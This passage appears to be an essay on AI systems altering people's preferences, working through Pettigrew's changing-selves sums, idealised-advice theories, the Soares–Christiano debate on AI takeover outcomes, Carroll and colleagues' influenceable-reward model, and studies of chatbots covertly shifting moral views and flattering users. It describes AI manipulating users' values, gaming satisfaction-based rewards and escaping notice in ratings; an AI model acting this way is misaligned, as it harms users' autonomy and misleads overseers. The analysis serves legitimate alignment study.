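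We could give each self some say instead of choosing between them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the most detailed account of how to do this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), which treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She makes decisions on behalf of the whole group, much as a government does for citizens who want different things.

To score a possible life, we take the rating that each self in that life would give it, multiply each rating by that self's weight and add the results:

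U(life) = α₁U₁(life) + α₂U₂(life) + … + αₙUₙ(life).

Here U₁ is the first self's rating, α₁ is the weight we give her, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. To keep the sum short, let Ana have one self before the agent's intervention and one after it, with a weight of one half each:

| | Earlier self's rating | Later self's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves her alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
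| The agent makes her rate the garden 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| The agent makes her rate the garden 20 | 2 | 20 | 11 |

In Pettigrew's method, only the selves who would exist in a life rate it. If the agent leaves Ana alone, no altered Ana ever exists, so the open life scores 8 here instead of the 4.5 it got from a plain average of the two Anas' ratings. The agent therefore gains nothing by making her despise what she has lost.

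The agent can still win by making her love the garden more. If she rates the garden at 10, the alteration loses by 8 to 6, and if she rates it at 20, the alteration wins by 11 to 8. Giving the later self less weight only raises the rating the agent has to produce. If the later self's weight is w, the alteration wins when her rating of the garden is higher than 2 + 6/w. With a weight of one half, the agent needs a rating above 14. With a weight of one tenth, it needs a rating above 62, which may be no harder for an agent that can set her feelings as it likes.

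The agent also benefits as time passes. Suppose we count one self for each year of adult life and weight the selves equally. If the agent alters Ana after ten adult years and she then spends more than thirty years in the garden, her later selves hold more than three quarters of the weight, so the alteration wins even at a rating of 10.

Pettigrew saw that equal weights have this kind of result and called it the Stoic objection, after the ancient philosophers who advised people to adjust their desires to the world. Research on police recruits suggests that training makes them value conformity more, so people can partly choose their future values by choosing a career. Suppose a woman rates life in her oppressive society 2. If she spends her life reforming it, her past, present and future selves will all rate life in the slightly freer society 4. If she teaches herself to love the oppression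 instead, her past and present selves will rate her life 2, but her future self will rate it 9. With equal weights, reform scores 4 and learning to love the oppression scores (2 + 2 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.3, so she should learn to love it. Pettigrew calls advice of this sort monstrous.

Pettigrew replies that we may give less weight to selves whose values are far from our present ones. He follows Parfit, who argued that we can reasonably care less about later selves with whom we have weaker psychological connections. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. A stronger objection from the retired Fernando would reflect values further from those he holds now, so it would count for less.

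This can stop Ana's agent from winning just by making her love the garden more, if the later self's weight shrinks fast enough. Suppose the later self has a weight of one half when she rates the garden 10, eight points above the earlier rating of 2. The alteration then scores 2 + (1/2 × 8) = 6. Suppose also that her weight falls in inverse proportion to the distance between the ratings. If the agent raises her rating to 20, the distance grows to 18 points and her weight falls to 4/18, or about 0.22. The score is still 2 + (4/18 × 18) = 6, and it stays at 6 however much higher her rating goes. If the weight falls more slowly than this, a strong enough alteration still wins.

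But the same discount applies to good changes. A selfish youth would give little weight to the saint he might become, simply because the saint's values are so unlike his own. Once the agent has altered Ana, she makes decisions with her new values, and the values she had when she loved the open life are now remote to her. Pettigrew accepts that people's weights will change over time, and argues that this needn't make them irrational. But the rescuer will get different answers depending on whether he uses the weights Ana had before the alteration or the ones she has now.

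Pettigrew also allows a person to give no weight to a self whose values are morally abhorrent to her. This would exclude the woman who learns to love oppression. To apply this rule to Ana, though, we would need to know whether loving a sealed garden is abhorrent or just unusual, and we can't learn that by adding up ratings.

### Whether one self's 10 equals another's

All of these sums assume that a point means the same thing to both Anas. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. The average is meaningless unless we first convert them to one scale.

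We can at least give each self's numbers a meaning by offering her gambles, as economists do. We score the worst life the earlier Ana can imagine as 0 and the best as 10. We then ask her what chance of getting the best life, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as good as having the open life for certain. If she says 80%, her rating of the open life is (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 10) = 8. We can do the same with the later Ana. But each scale only measures how a life compares with the best and worst that one self can imagine, and either scale could have run from 0 to 100 instead.

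The economist John Harsanyi suggested asking a third person who understands two people well enough to compare being one of them in one situation with being the other in another. Pettigrew doubts that this would work for the selves he is concerned with. He has no children, and he isn't sure he could compare losing his job now with the distress he would feel as a father if his child lost theirs. If Paul is right about transformative experience, Pettigrew can't make that comparison. An outsider would find it no easier to say whether Ana loves the garden more than she used to love the open life.

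Another method gives every self the same top and bottom score. If the scale stops at 10, the later Ana can't rate the garden 20, and with equal weights the alteration can't score more than 6. This would protect her from an agent that only intensifies her feelings. But it would also treat the mild preferences of a man who has never cared much about anything as if they were as strong as a devoted mother's, because each person's favourite outcome scores 10. The agent could also exploit this method by leaving Ana unable to imagine anything better than the garden, so that she would rate it 10 even if she didn't love it intensely.

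Pettigrew rejects the standard methods for comparing selves, though he thinks a related one succeeds. We have no reason to trust the scores of 6, 8 and 11 unless someone can make such comparisons. Even if someone can, an agent can still raise the later score at will.

### Requiring both selves to agree

We could avoid comparing ratings by requiring that a person approve of a change both before and after it. The agent's alteration fails this rule because Ana would have refused it beforehand. The rescuer's attempt to restore her also fails, because she refuses it now. The rule protects a person from unwanted change whatever condition she is in, even one that someone else has just forced on her.

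Requiring both selves to agree also permits some changes that it shouldn't. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He rates parenthood 128 and a childless life 120. If he adopts, he will become disenchanted with life in general and rate parenthood 12 and childlessness 8. He prefers adoption both before and after, so a government that nudged him into it would have the agreement of both selves, even though he would have exchanged a life he rated 120 for one he rates 12.

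To fix this, Pettigrew asks both selves for a weighted score instead of a momentary preference. If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adoption scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99 and staying childless scores 120, so the nudge fails, as it should.

The remedy gives a more surprising answer about a second man, who would love being a father but doesn't want to be one. He rates childlessness 12 and parenthood 8, but after adopting he would rate parenthood 128. Pettigrew first presents a nudge towards adoption here as plainly illegitimate, because it gives the man a new goal instead of helping him reach one he has. But with the same weights, adoption scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38 and childlessness scores 12, so Pettigrew accepts that the nudge is legitimate. If the man's later rating had been only 20, adoption would have scored 11 and the nudge would have been illegitimate.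 So under this version of the agreement rule, the new feelings can again outweigh the present ones if they are strong enough.

The simpler rule, that the person must actually prefer the change both before and after it, is harder for an agent to defeat. The agent can install the later preference, but not the earlier one unless it has already altered the person. The rule is therefore a good minimum for anyone who proposes to change a competent adult, though meeting it doesn't show that the change is good.

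### A better-informed Ana

If both Anas are poor judges, perhaps we should ask a better one. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard on his stomach. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who knows all about his body and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, what is good for a person is what such an idealised version of him would want him to want in his actual circumstances.

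This goes further than hypothetical consent, which depends on what Ana would have agreed to with the values she had. An ideal adviser might have different values, because learning more might change them.

The method works well for Lonnie because he and Lonnie-Plus both want him to feel better, and only Lonnie-Plus knows how. Ana's earlier and later selves disagree about how to live, not about the facts of the garden. The earlier Ana might still prefer the open life even if she knew everything about the garden, while the later Ana already knows all this and prefers the garden. Idealising both of them may therefore produce two ideal advisers who disagree.

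A defender of Railton could reply that neither woman is fully informed until she knows what both lives are like from the inside. David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) raises a difficulty for this reply. An adviser who needs first-hand knowledge of many lives would have to live them one after another, and each would affect how she experienced the next. A year of danger would feel different to someone who had just spent ten years in the garden. We could wipe her memory between lives, but she would need all the memories back at the end to compare them. She would then look back on all the lives with a single personality, and what had delighted her in one life might now bore her.

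In a passage Villiger quotes, Sobel also describes "revelatory experiences", which make us feel the importance of facts we already knew. This seems to support the later Ana, who may say she had known the garden was peaceful but had never understood what peace was worth. But an agent could give her a similar feeling about a cellar, and it would seem to her just as much an insight.

Connie Rosati made a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). How we respond to information depends on what we are like. A timid woman and a bold one can watch the same film of a mountain rescue and draw opposite lessons from it. If the ideal adviser has a temperament, it will affect how she responds to everything she learns, and if we change it to remove that influence, we have to choose another one for her. An adviser who had absorbed thousands of lives might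 also be so unlike Ana that Ana would have no reason to accept her advice. Sobel suggested that such an adviser might see our limited lives as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for whole populations in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what the first superintelligent AI should aim to do. He begins with a man who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The man picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished they were. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agreed.

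Yudkowsky anticipated some of the trouble this could cause. He called uncertainty in the prediction "spread", conflict among a person's extrapolated wishes "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as she is now "distance". The diamond involves almost no distance, since we could open the box and show him. If an AI told Ana that her extrapolated volition was for a sealed garden, and that she would need several centuries of study to see why, the distance would be enormous, and she would have no way to tell whether the claim was a profound insight, a mistake or a lie.

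The proposal also does not resolve the disagreement between the two Anas, because it extrapolates from the person Ana wishes she were. The earlier Ana may wish she were braver, while the later Ana may wish she had never wanted to leave. The agent gave the later Ana that wish as part of the alteration, so extrapolating from her would extend the alteration further.

### Who does the idealising

Suppose someone could simulate Ana perfectly and let the simulated Ana reflect for as long as she liked. They would still have to decide what she should read, whom she should talk to, and in what order. She might conclude that safety was overrated if she spent the first ten years among explorers, but underrated if she spent them nursing people hurt in avalanches. Letting her do both wouldn't solve the problem, because the first experience could shape what she made of the second.

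He would also have to decide which of her attitudes were errors. Pettigrew shows how hard this is even for a question about pensions. A woman pays £140 a month into her scheme, and an official wants to nudge her to pay £200. She knows that the extra £60 would bring her more happiness in retirement than it does now, but she cares much less about the distant future than about the present. Some theorists think it irrational to discount the future so steeply. They would remove this attitude before asking the idealised woman what she wants, and would find that she approves of the nudge. Others consider the attitude permissible and would leave it alone, so they may find that she doesn't approve.

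The choice is starker in Ana's case, because the agent could treat her taste for an open life as a bias and remove it, and the rescuer could do the same with her attachment to the garden. Each would then honestly report that an unbiased Ana agreed with him.

Idealising can therefore resemble the alteration it was meant to judge. It changes what someone cares about, and the resulting person will probably approve of the process. The main difference is that it changes an imagined or simulated person instead of a real one. Her approval doesn't show that the method is good, since a simulated Ana whom the agent had brainwashed would also approve.

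We could let the real Ana choose the method. That would respect her more than using a method she rejects, but she might choose badly, for example by trusting a teacher who would mislead her. We might then ask which method she would choose if she were wiser, but answering that would require a method for making her wiser. We would also have to decide which Ana should choose.

Ana could become better informed in small steps, deciding after each one whether she still trusted the process before taking the next. This looks safer than one large change, but small changes can add up to a large one. If each step raised her rating of the garden by a tenth of a point, she would go from 2 to 10 in eighty steps, and might never notice one worth refusing. Before she starts, someone should show her where the steps are likely to lead, and people outside the process should be able to talk to her along the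 way.

Idealisation is most reliable when the answer doesn't depend on these choices. If the garden's well were slowly poisoning Ana, almost any method would lead both versions of her to want different water, provided they still cared about her health. Knowing about the poison would correct a mistake by her own standards, as in the case of Lonnie and the milk. But if the water were clean, the two Anas might still disagree about the garden, however much they learned.

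## Why an AI that values human satisfaction might alter humans

A person is satisfied when her life matches what she wants. Someone with enough power over her can bring this about by changing her life or by changing what she wants, and a very capable AI might need far fewer resources to change what she wants. Suppose an AI can support Ana's open life, with its cities and strangers, for 100 units of energy a year. Altering her to want life in the garden would take 50 units once, and the garden would use 1 unit a year. If the AI values nothing about Ana except how highly she rates her life, the garden is better in every respect, because it takes 51 units in the first year instead of 100 and she rates her life there 10 instead of 8.

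Caring more about her satisfaction wouldn't make this AI less likely to alter her, because even with energy to spare, it would prefer a satisfaction of 10 to one of 8. An AI that cared only slightly would also want to alter her to save energy for other purposes.

### One preference among millions

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a hopeful argument that an AI might care slightly about people. According to this argument, the texts that AIs learn from often mention free people getting what they want, so an AI might pick up a weak preference for this among its millions or billions of preferences. It might then devote a billionth of the universe to that preference, which would still be far more than humanity has ever had.

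They doubt that AIs will acquire preferences in this way. But even if one did, they think its other preferences would affect how it acted on this one. They compare it to people who want to preserve nature. Given the power, such people probably wouldn't preserve all of it exactly as it is, because they also dislike suffering. They might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and if they kept the larvae that tunnel through living animals, they might make the larvae give an anaesthetic first. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them to suit its other preferences.

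An AI's other preferences needn't conflict with its preference for satisfied humans. Suppose an AI prefers humans to be satisfied and also slightly prefers predictable things. Many populations could be equally satisfied, and some would be more predictable than others. The AI could meet both preferences by making people satisfied and predictable. With a billion other preferences, it would have many reasons to favour one kind of satisfied human over another, and present-day humans are unlikely to be the kind that suits it best.

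The phrase "free people getting what they want" can also be read in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several illustrations, which they don't intend as predictions. An AI might grant every wish, including one person's wish for humanity to end. It might separate people for their safety and give each a limited supply of wishes, which all but the most careful would use to ruin their minds or lives. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they came to resent it, or let them change but steer the changes towards its own tastes. In most of these examples the AI doesn't alter anyone, and the AI that enforces the values of the 2020s goes wrong by refusing to let people change.

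The comparison with conservation makes it plausible that a weak preference would get mixed up with other preferences, but it doesn't show how much editing to expect. Some people value wilderness because nobody has interfered with it, and would leave even the parasites alone. An AI with a similar attitude to humans would have a reason not to edit them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this is one very particular way of caring about people, and that developers are unlikely to produce it by accident. They accept that someone could in principle build an AI that does what people mean, but not with today's coarse training methods and under pressure to be first.

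### Would a kind AI stop when people objected?

Soares had debated a closely related question online in 2023 with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to the confident claim that AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. He pointed out that humans, the only intelligent minds we have observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He therefore found it strange to be sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way.

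Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about what the weaker creature itself wants. He said that people who are kind to cows try to work out what the cows want, rather than just enjoying having them around, and avoid doing anything the cows would consider perverse if they understood it.

Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought most of the many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weak agent would turn out badly. He asked whether an AI should let a baby grow up. Growing up will replace nearly everything the baby wants, and the baby has never asked for it.

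Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend the same five dollars satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Both options cost the same and leave the fish satisfied, so he would choose the one that alters them because he loves friendship. He expected that humans who met a young alien species would do much the same.

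Oliver Habryka suspected that an AI with some concern for human-like beings would prefer idealised humans of its own design to the humans who exist. Another participant in the discussion thought this might well happen, but bet that the idealised humans would still be people in the ways that matter.

Christiano replied that when we try to help creatures out of ordinary kindness and they really dislike the help we propose, we try something else. He conceded that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way those people considered as bad as murder, but he thought most of us would first consult the people we wanted to help.

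Soares answered that he was mainly imagining creatures with rather inconsistent preferences, not creatures who disliked the help. Such creatures "endorse each step of the chain" and arrive somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had first worked out their extrapolated volition. An AI that stopped whenever people objected wouldn't prevent this, because nobody would object. He added that it is easy to wreck people by giving them power before wisdom. Many teenagers, for example, have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one permanently if they could.

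Christiano thought an AI could avoid killing everyone without extrapolating anyone's volition. When people try to respect each other's preferences, they usually allow each other autonomy and consider what the other person wants now. Someone else asked why an agent that feared ruining an alien species couldn't just leave it alone.

Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with arbitrary goals would warp existing humans in a direction it preferred instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument made this at least 1-in-1,000 likely, but he hadn't settled on a final view. He was conceding only that humans might survive, without suggesting that they would be better off. Christiano called it "totally plausible" that an AI would care about what happens to humans in ways that conflict with our own preferences. Their main dispute was about extinction,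 and neither ruled out that an AI might keep people alive and change them.

### Before or after

Christiano's rule protects Ana only if the AI consults her before altering her mind. If it describes the garden to her first, she will judge it by values the AI didn't give her. She will compare a 2 with an 8 and refuse, and the AI will have to try something else. If it alters her first and then asks, she will say yes. Asking only afterwards therefore doesn't constrain an AI that can reliably alter people, because it can make them approve of the change.

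A designer could easily leave this loophole open by mistake. Someone who tells an AI never to do anything people object to may mean people as they are now, but the instruction doesn't specify whether their views count before or after they are altered. An instruction to do only what people will be glad of wrongly relies on their views afterwards. Asking Ana beforehand how she will feel afterwards doesn't close the loophole either, because she may truthfully predict that she will love the garden and still not want to go.

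Asking beforehand works only if the AI hasn't already prepared the answer, tells the truth and accepts a refusal. Even then, it may not protect someone from the gradual drift that worried Soares. Suppose the AI offers Ana a series of moves, a year apart, and each new home changes what she values:

| | Open life | Cottage | Estate with a gate | Sealed garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at the start | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
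| After a year in the cottage | 5 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| After a year on the estate | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| After a year in the garden | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

At the start, Ana prefers the cottage to her present life, so she agrees to move there. A year later she prefers the estate to the cottage, and a year after that, the garden to the estate. Before each move, the AI describes the next home accurately and asks whether she wants to go. She agrees every time and is glad afterward. But at the start she would have refused to go straight to the garden, and now that she lives there, she wouldn't go back.

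If the AI can foresee the whole series, it should tell her about the garden before she moves to the cottage. The news would still put her off after a year in the cottage, when she rates the garden 4. But once she lives on the estate, hearing that the garden comes next would make her keener.

Nobody can ask a person to consent to a whole series of changes if nobody knows where it will lead, and many good lives develop this way. A woman might take an evening class, then a degree, then a job abroad, and become someone her younger self would have found baffling. We don't usually think her teachers wronged her, but they didn't choose the evening class because they knew she would end up abroad. An AI that can predict people well might choose an early change because of the later one it leads to.

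### Niceness and boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of the kindness Christiano had in mind, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks a key part of being nice is responding directly to others' preferences and giving those preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, even if you think they waste their lives. Being nice also means helping others on their own terms when you can do so easily.

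An AI could give Ana's preferences a lot of weight and still conclude that it should replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. But this would be an odd way of responding to her, since she has to have a preference before anyone can respond to it. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which aims only to satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because it has trouble with possible people. The contented Ana is similar to a possible person, because nobody loves the garden before the alteration, and by putting her there the AI would be serving someone it has yet to create.

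Carlsmith also stresses boundaries. Liberal societies let people with different values live together by treating some matters as each person's own business. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but wanting to stop them would be what Carlsmith calls a "meddling preference", a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs. Ana's mind is properly hers if anything is, so an AI's wish that she would rate her life more highly is also a meddling preference, even if it sounds generous.

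Boundaries have exceptions. For example, nobody may torture a child, even in the privacy of their own home. Carlsmith observes that in *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky gives the humans a reason of this kind for interfering with the Babyeaters. The Superhappies could give the same reason for altering humans, so an appeal to boundaries won't answer them unless scraped knees and heartbreaks fall outside the exception.

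Carlsmith is mainly asking how people should treat others with different values, including AIs. He doesn't assume that AIs will be nice to us. In the future that Yudkowsky fears, AIs have all the power, so only their ethics could make them respect a boundary. Ana would be safe only if the AI's ethics kept it from interfering with her mind. The same ethics would make it reluctant to restore her old values if someone else had altered her.

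### A model in which the AI can change the person

Most methods for training AI to do what people want assume that what they want stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when it changes in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she goes back to eating badly and is truly satisfied.

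Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. In each period the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the action affects which state comes next. A reward function scores what happens. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects how she rates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores from the same person at different times. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world:

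T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The transition function gives the probability of the next state of the world, s, and the next state of the person, θ, given the present state of both and the AI's action, a. In the ordinary model, the best policy is the one that earns the most reward. Here, one θ may rank a policy first and another may rank it last, so there may be no best policy until someone decides which θ's scores to count.

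### Three ways to score Ana's life

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, three of which give simple answers about Ana. Suppose the AI is planning for ten periods. If it leaves her alone, she lives in the open and rates every period 8. If it intervenes, it puts her in the garden at once, but the alteration takes effect only after the first period, so she still rates that period 2.

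| Whose ratings count | Leave her alone | Alter her |
|---|---|---|
| Her final self's | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Her initial self's | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Those of her self at each moment | 10 × 8 = 80 | 2 + (9 × 10) = 92 |

Ana's final self rates each period 10 with the alteration and 8 without it. She gives the first period a 10 in hindsight, although she hated it at the time. Her initial self rates each period 2 with the alteration and 8 without it. Under the third method, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, Ana rates each period as she lives through it. The alteration again scores higher, by 92 to 80 in total.

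Under real-time reward, the person who lives through each period is the one who judges it, which can make it seem the fairest of the three. Whether it favours altering Ana depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over *n* periods, altering her scores 2 + 10(*n* − 1) and leaving her alone scores 8*n*. The two are equal at four periods, and altering her scores higher from the fifth onwards. A more painful first period would only delay this. If she rated it −100, altering her would score higher from the fifty-sixth period.

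Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible states, where the change is permanent. Under real-time reward, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change her if the average reward it can achieve afterward is higher than the best average it can achieve without changing her.

Planning only a short way ahead isn't a reliable remedy. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a recommender system more reward today but leaves the user disillusioned with its recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead serves the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it until the end.

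Like Pettigrew's sums, real-time reward treats a point as worth the same to every self. Carroll and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong, using the example of a person who has two possible states and prefers in both that the AI do nothing. In her normal state, she rates inaction 5 and interference 0. Interference puts her in a more enthusiastic state, in which she rates inaction 25 and interference 20, and inaction returns her to normal. Over ten periods, leaving her alone scores 50, while interfering nine times and then stopping scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. An AI that maximizes real-time reward would therefore keep interfering with her, even though she prefers inaction in both states.

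### What common training methods reward

Developers seldom choose among these rules deliberately, but Carroll and colleagues argue that they often adopt one through the way they collect feedback. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time. Each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, so the system in effect maximises real-time reward. It can do this by finding videos she likes or by changing her into someone who clicks more.

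Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues therefore think RLHF most resembles judging by the final self's preferences, a rule they say gives "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores what the person thought beforehand. A model can win these comparisons by being right, but also by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Researchers have found that models trained this way do flatter people.

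These resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that people in the same state all respond alike, and on what we count as a period. If a period is one word of the answer, the rater's final self gives the verdict. If it is the whole answer, the same training looks more like a rule based only on the next step. The person whose approval the training rewards is usually a paid rater reading one answer, not someone who has used the model for years. From this argument, we can tell what the training rewards, but not whether any chatbot has changed anyone's values.

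A developer could instead learn a person's preferences once, then use long simulated conversations to train the AI to serve those preferences. This approach is closest to the rule of judging everything by the initial self, which was the only one of the three rules that protected Ana.

### What the initial self locks out

A rule that counts only the initial self's ratings depends heavily on who the person is when the AI starts. If Ana is already in the garden at that point, the AI will keep her there, and will alter her again if her old love of the open life returns.

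Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who hates conspiracy theories but would come to love them if the AI exposed him to them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, then under the rule the AI should keep him one, and convert him back if he recovers. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for more conspiracies.

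The rule also blocks changes for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same worry about a whole civilisation, using the example of an AI that enforces the values of the 2020s.

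A person may even ask for a change and not get it. Suppose Ana rates an evening at the opera 3 and an evening at home 6. She would like to learn to love opera, and after a year of lessons she would rate it 9. But if the AI scores every future evening by her present tastes, the opera will always get a 3, so the AI has no reason to arrange the lessons. It would have a reason only if it also counted her wish to change her tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions don't rate the change from one reward function to another.

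The rule can also drive people away from the values it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he is a poet, he will hate it. By his initial ratings, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, although he will then rate each period −10. Under real-time reward, the assistant should leave him alone, which is the better answer here.

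Asking permission beforehand has fewer of these drawbacks than maximising the initial self's ratings, although both let the earlier self prevent the alteration. If the AI must get Ana's permission before it changes her, she can refuse the garden and accept the opera lessons. If she later grows tired of the open life without any help from the AI, it has no reason to stop her, whereas an AI that maximises her initial ratings would, because it aims to fill her future with what she wants today.

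### Bob and Diana

The other five rules have problems too. One uses a single privileged standard, such as the person's extrapolated volition, to judge everything, but someone still has to choose that standard. Another allows the AI to act only if every self the person could become would be at least as satisfied with the result as with the AI doing nothing. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The rule also protects Ana, whose earlier self prefers being left alone. But when a person's possible selves disagree sharply, the AI may have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

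They also doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. Before Bob is converted, he gives the AI 10 points for each period in which it leaves him alone and −100 for each period in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Afterwards, he gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for being shown the theories. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two periods (20 to 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 to 30).

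Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. While she is tired, she gives the trainer 10 points for leaving her alone and −100 for a nudge. Exercise would give her energy, and she would then give −100 for being left alone and 100 for a nudge, even one she got while tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled if an AI converted Bob. Yet the two cases have the same numbers and structure, so any rule based only on those must treat them alike. To treat them differently, the AI would have to take into account that Diana ends up exercising and Bob ends up believing in conspiracies.

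## Measured effects of AI on people's values, and proposed limits

Nobody has shown that an AI system can alter a person the way the agent altered Ana, but researchers have measured smaller changes. Several also asked people to rate the chatbot involved. Developers use such ratings to train and compare chatbots, and might hope that users would complain if a system was changing them for the worse.

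### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each person then discussed eight of the acts with chatbots. In four of the discussions, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, a neutral chatbot avoided moral questions. People rated the acts again right after the discussions, and 47 of them rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

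| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and stayed there. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation. The shift was fairly narrow, since people's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers did not change consistently.

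The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which weakens the design because extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. The neutral condition alone doesn't rule out drift as the explanation, because its average could stay the same while high ratings fell and low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They did not compare the chatbot with a human or a leaflet making the same case, so the experiment can't show that AI is unusually persuasive.

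People rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of its influence, though some may have noticed and not minded. A developer who looked only at these ratings could not have told which chatbot was changing people's moral judgements.

### How much people change anyway

People's moral preferences also shift when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including their years on the waiting list, their past drinking and how many children depended on them. The researchers analyzed responses from 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks.

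Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who attended all five sessions answered each one ten times. If she chose one patient eight times and the other twice, she departed from her usual answer 20% of the time. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved difficult trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Someone who changes her answer may have thought harder or may just be tired, and a record of her choices doesn't show which. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some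 average of them or none of these.

Anyone who compares people's values before and after they use a chatbot will find some changes that the chatbot didn't cause. To measure its influence, researchers also need to know how those values would have changed without it.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had voted that every poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

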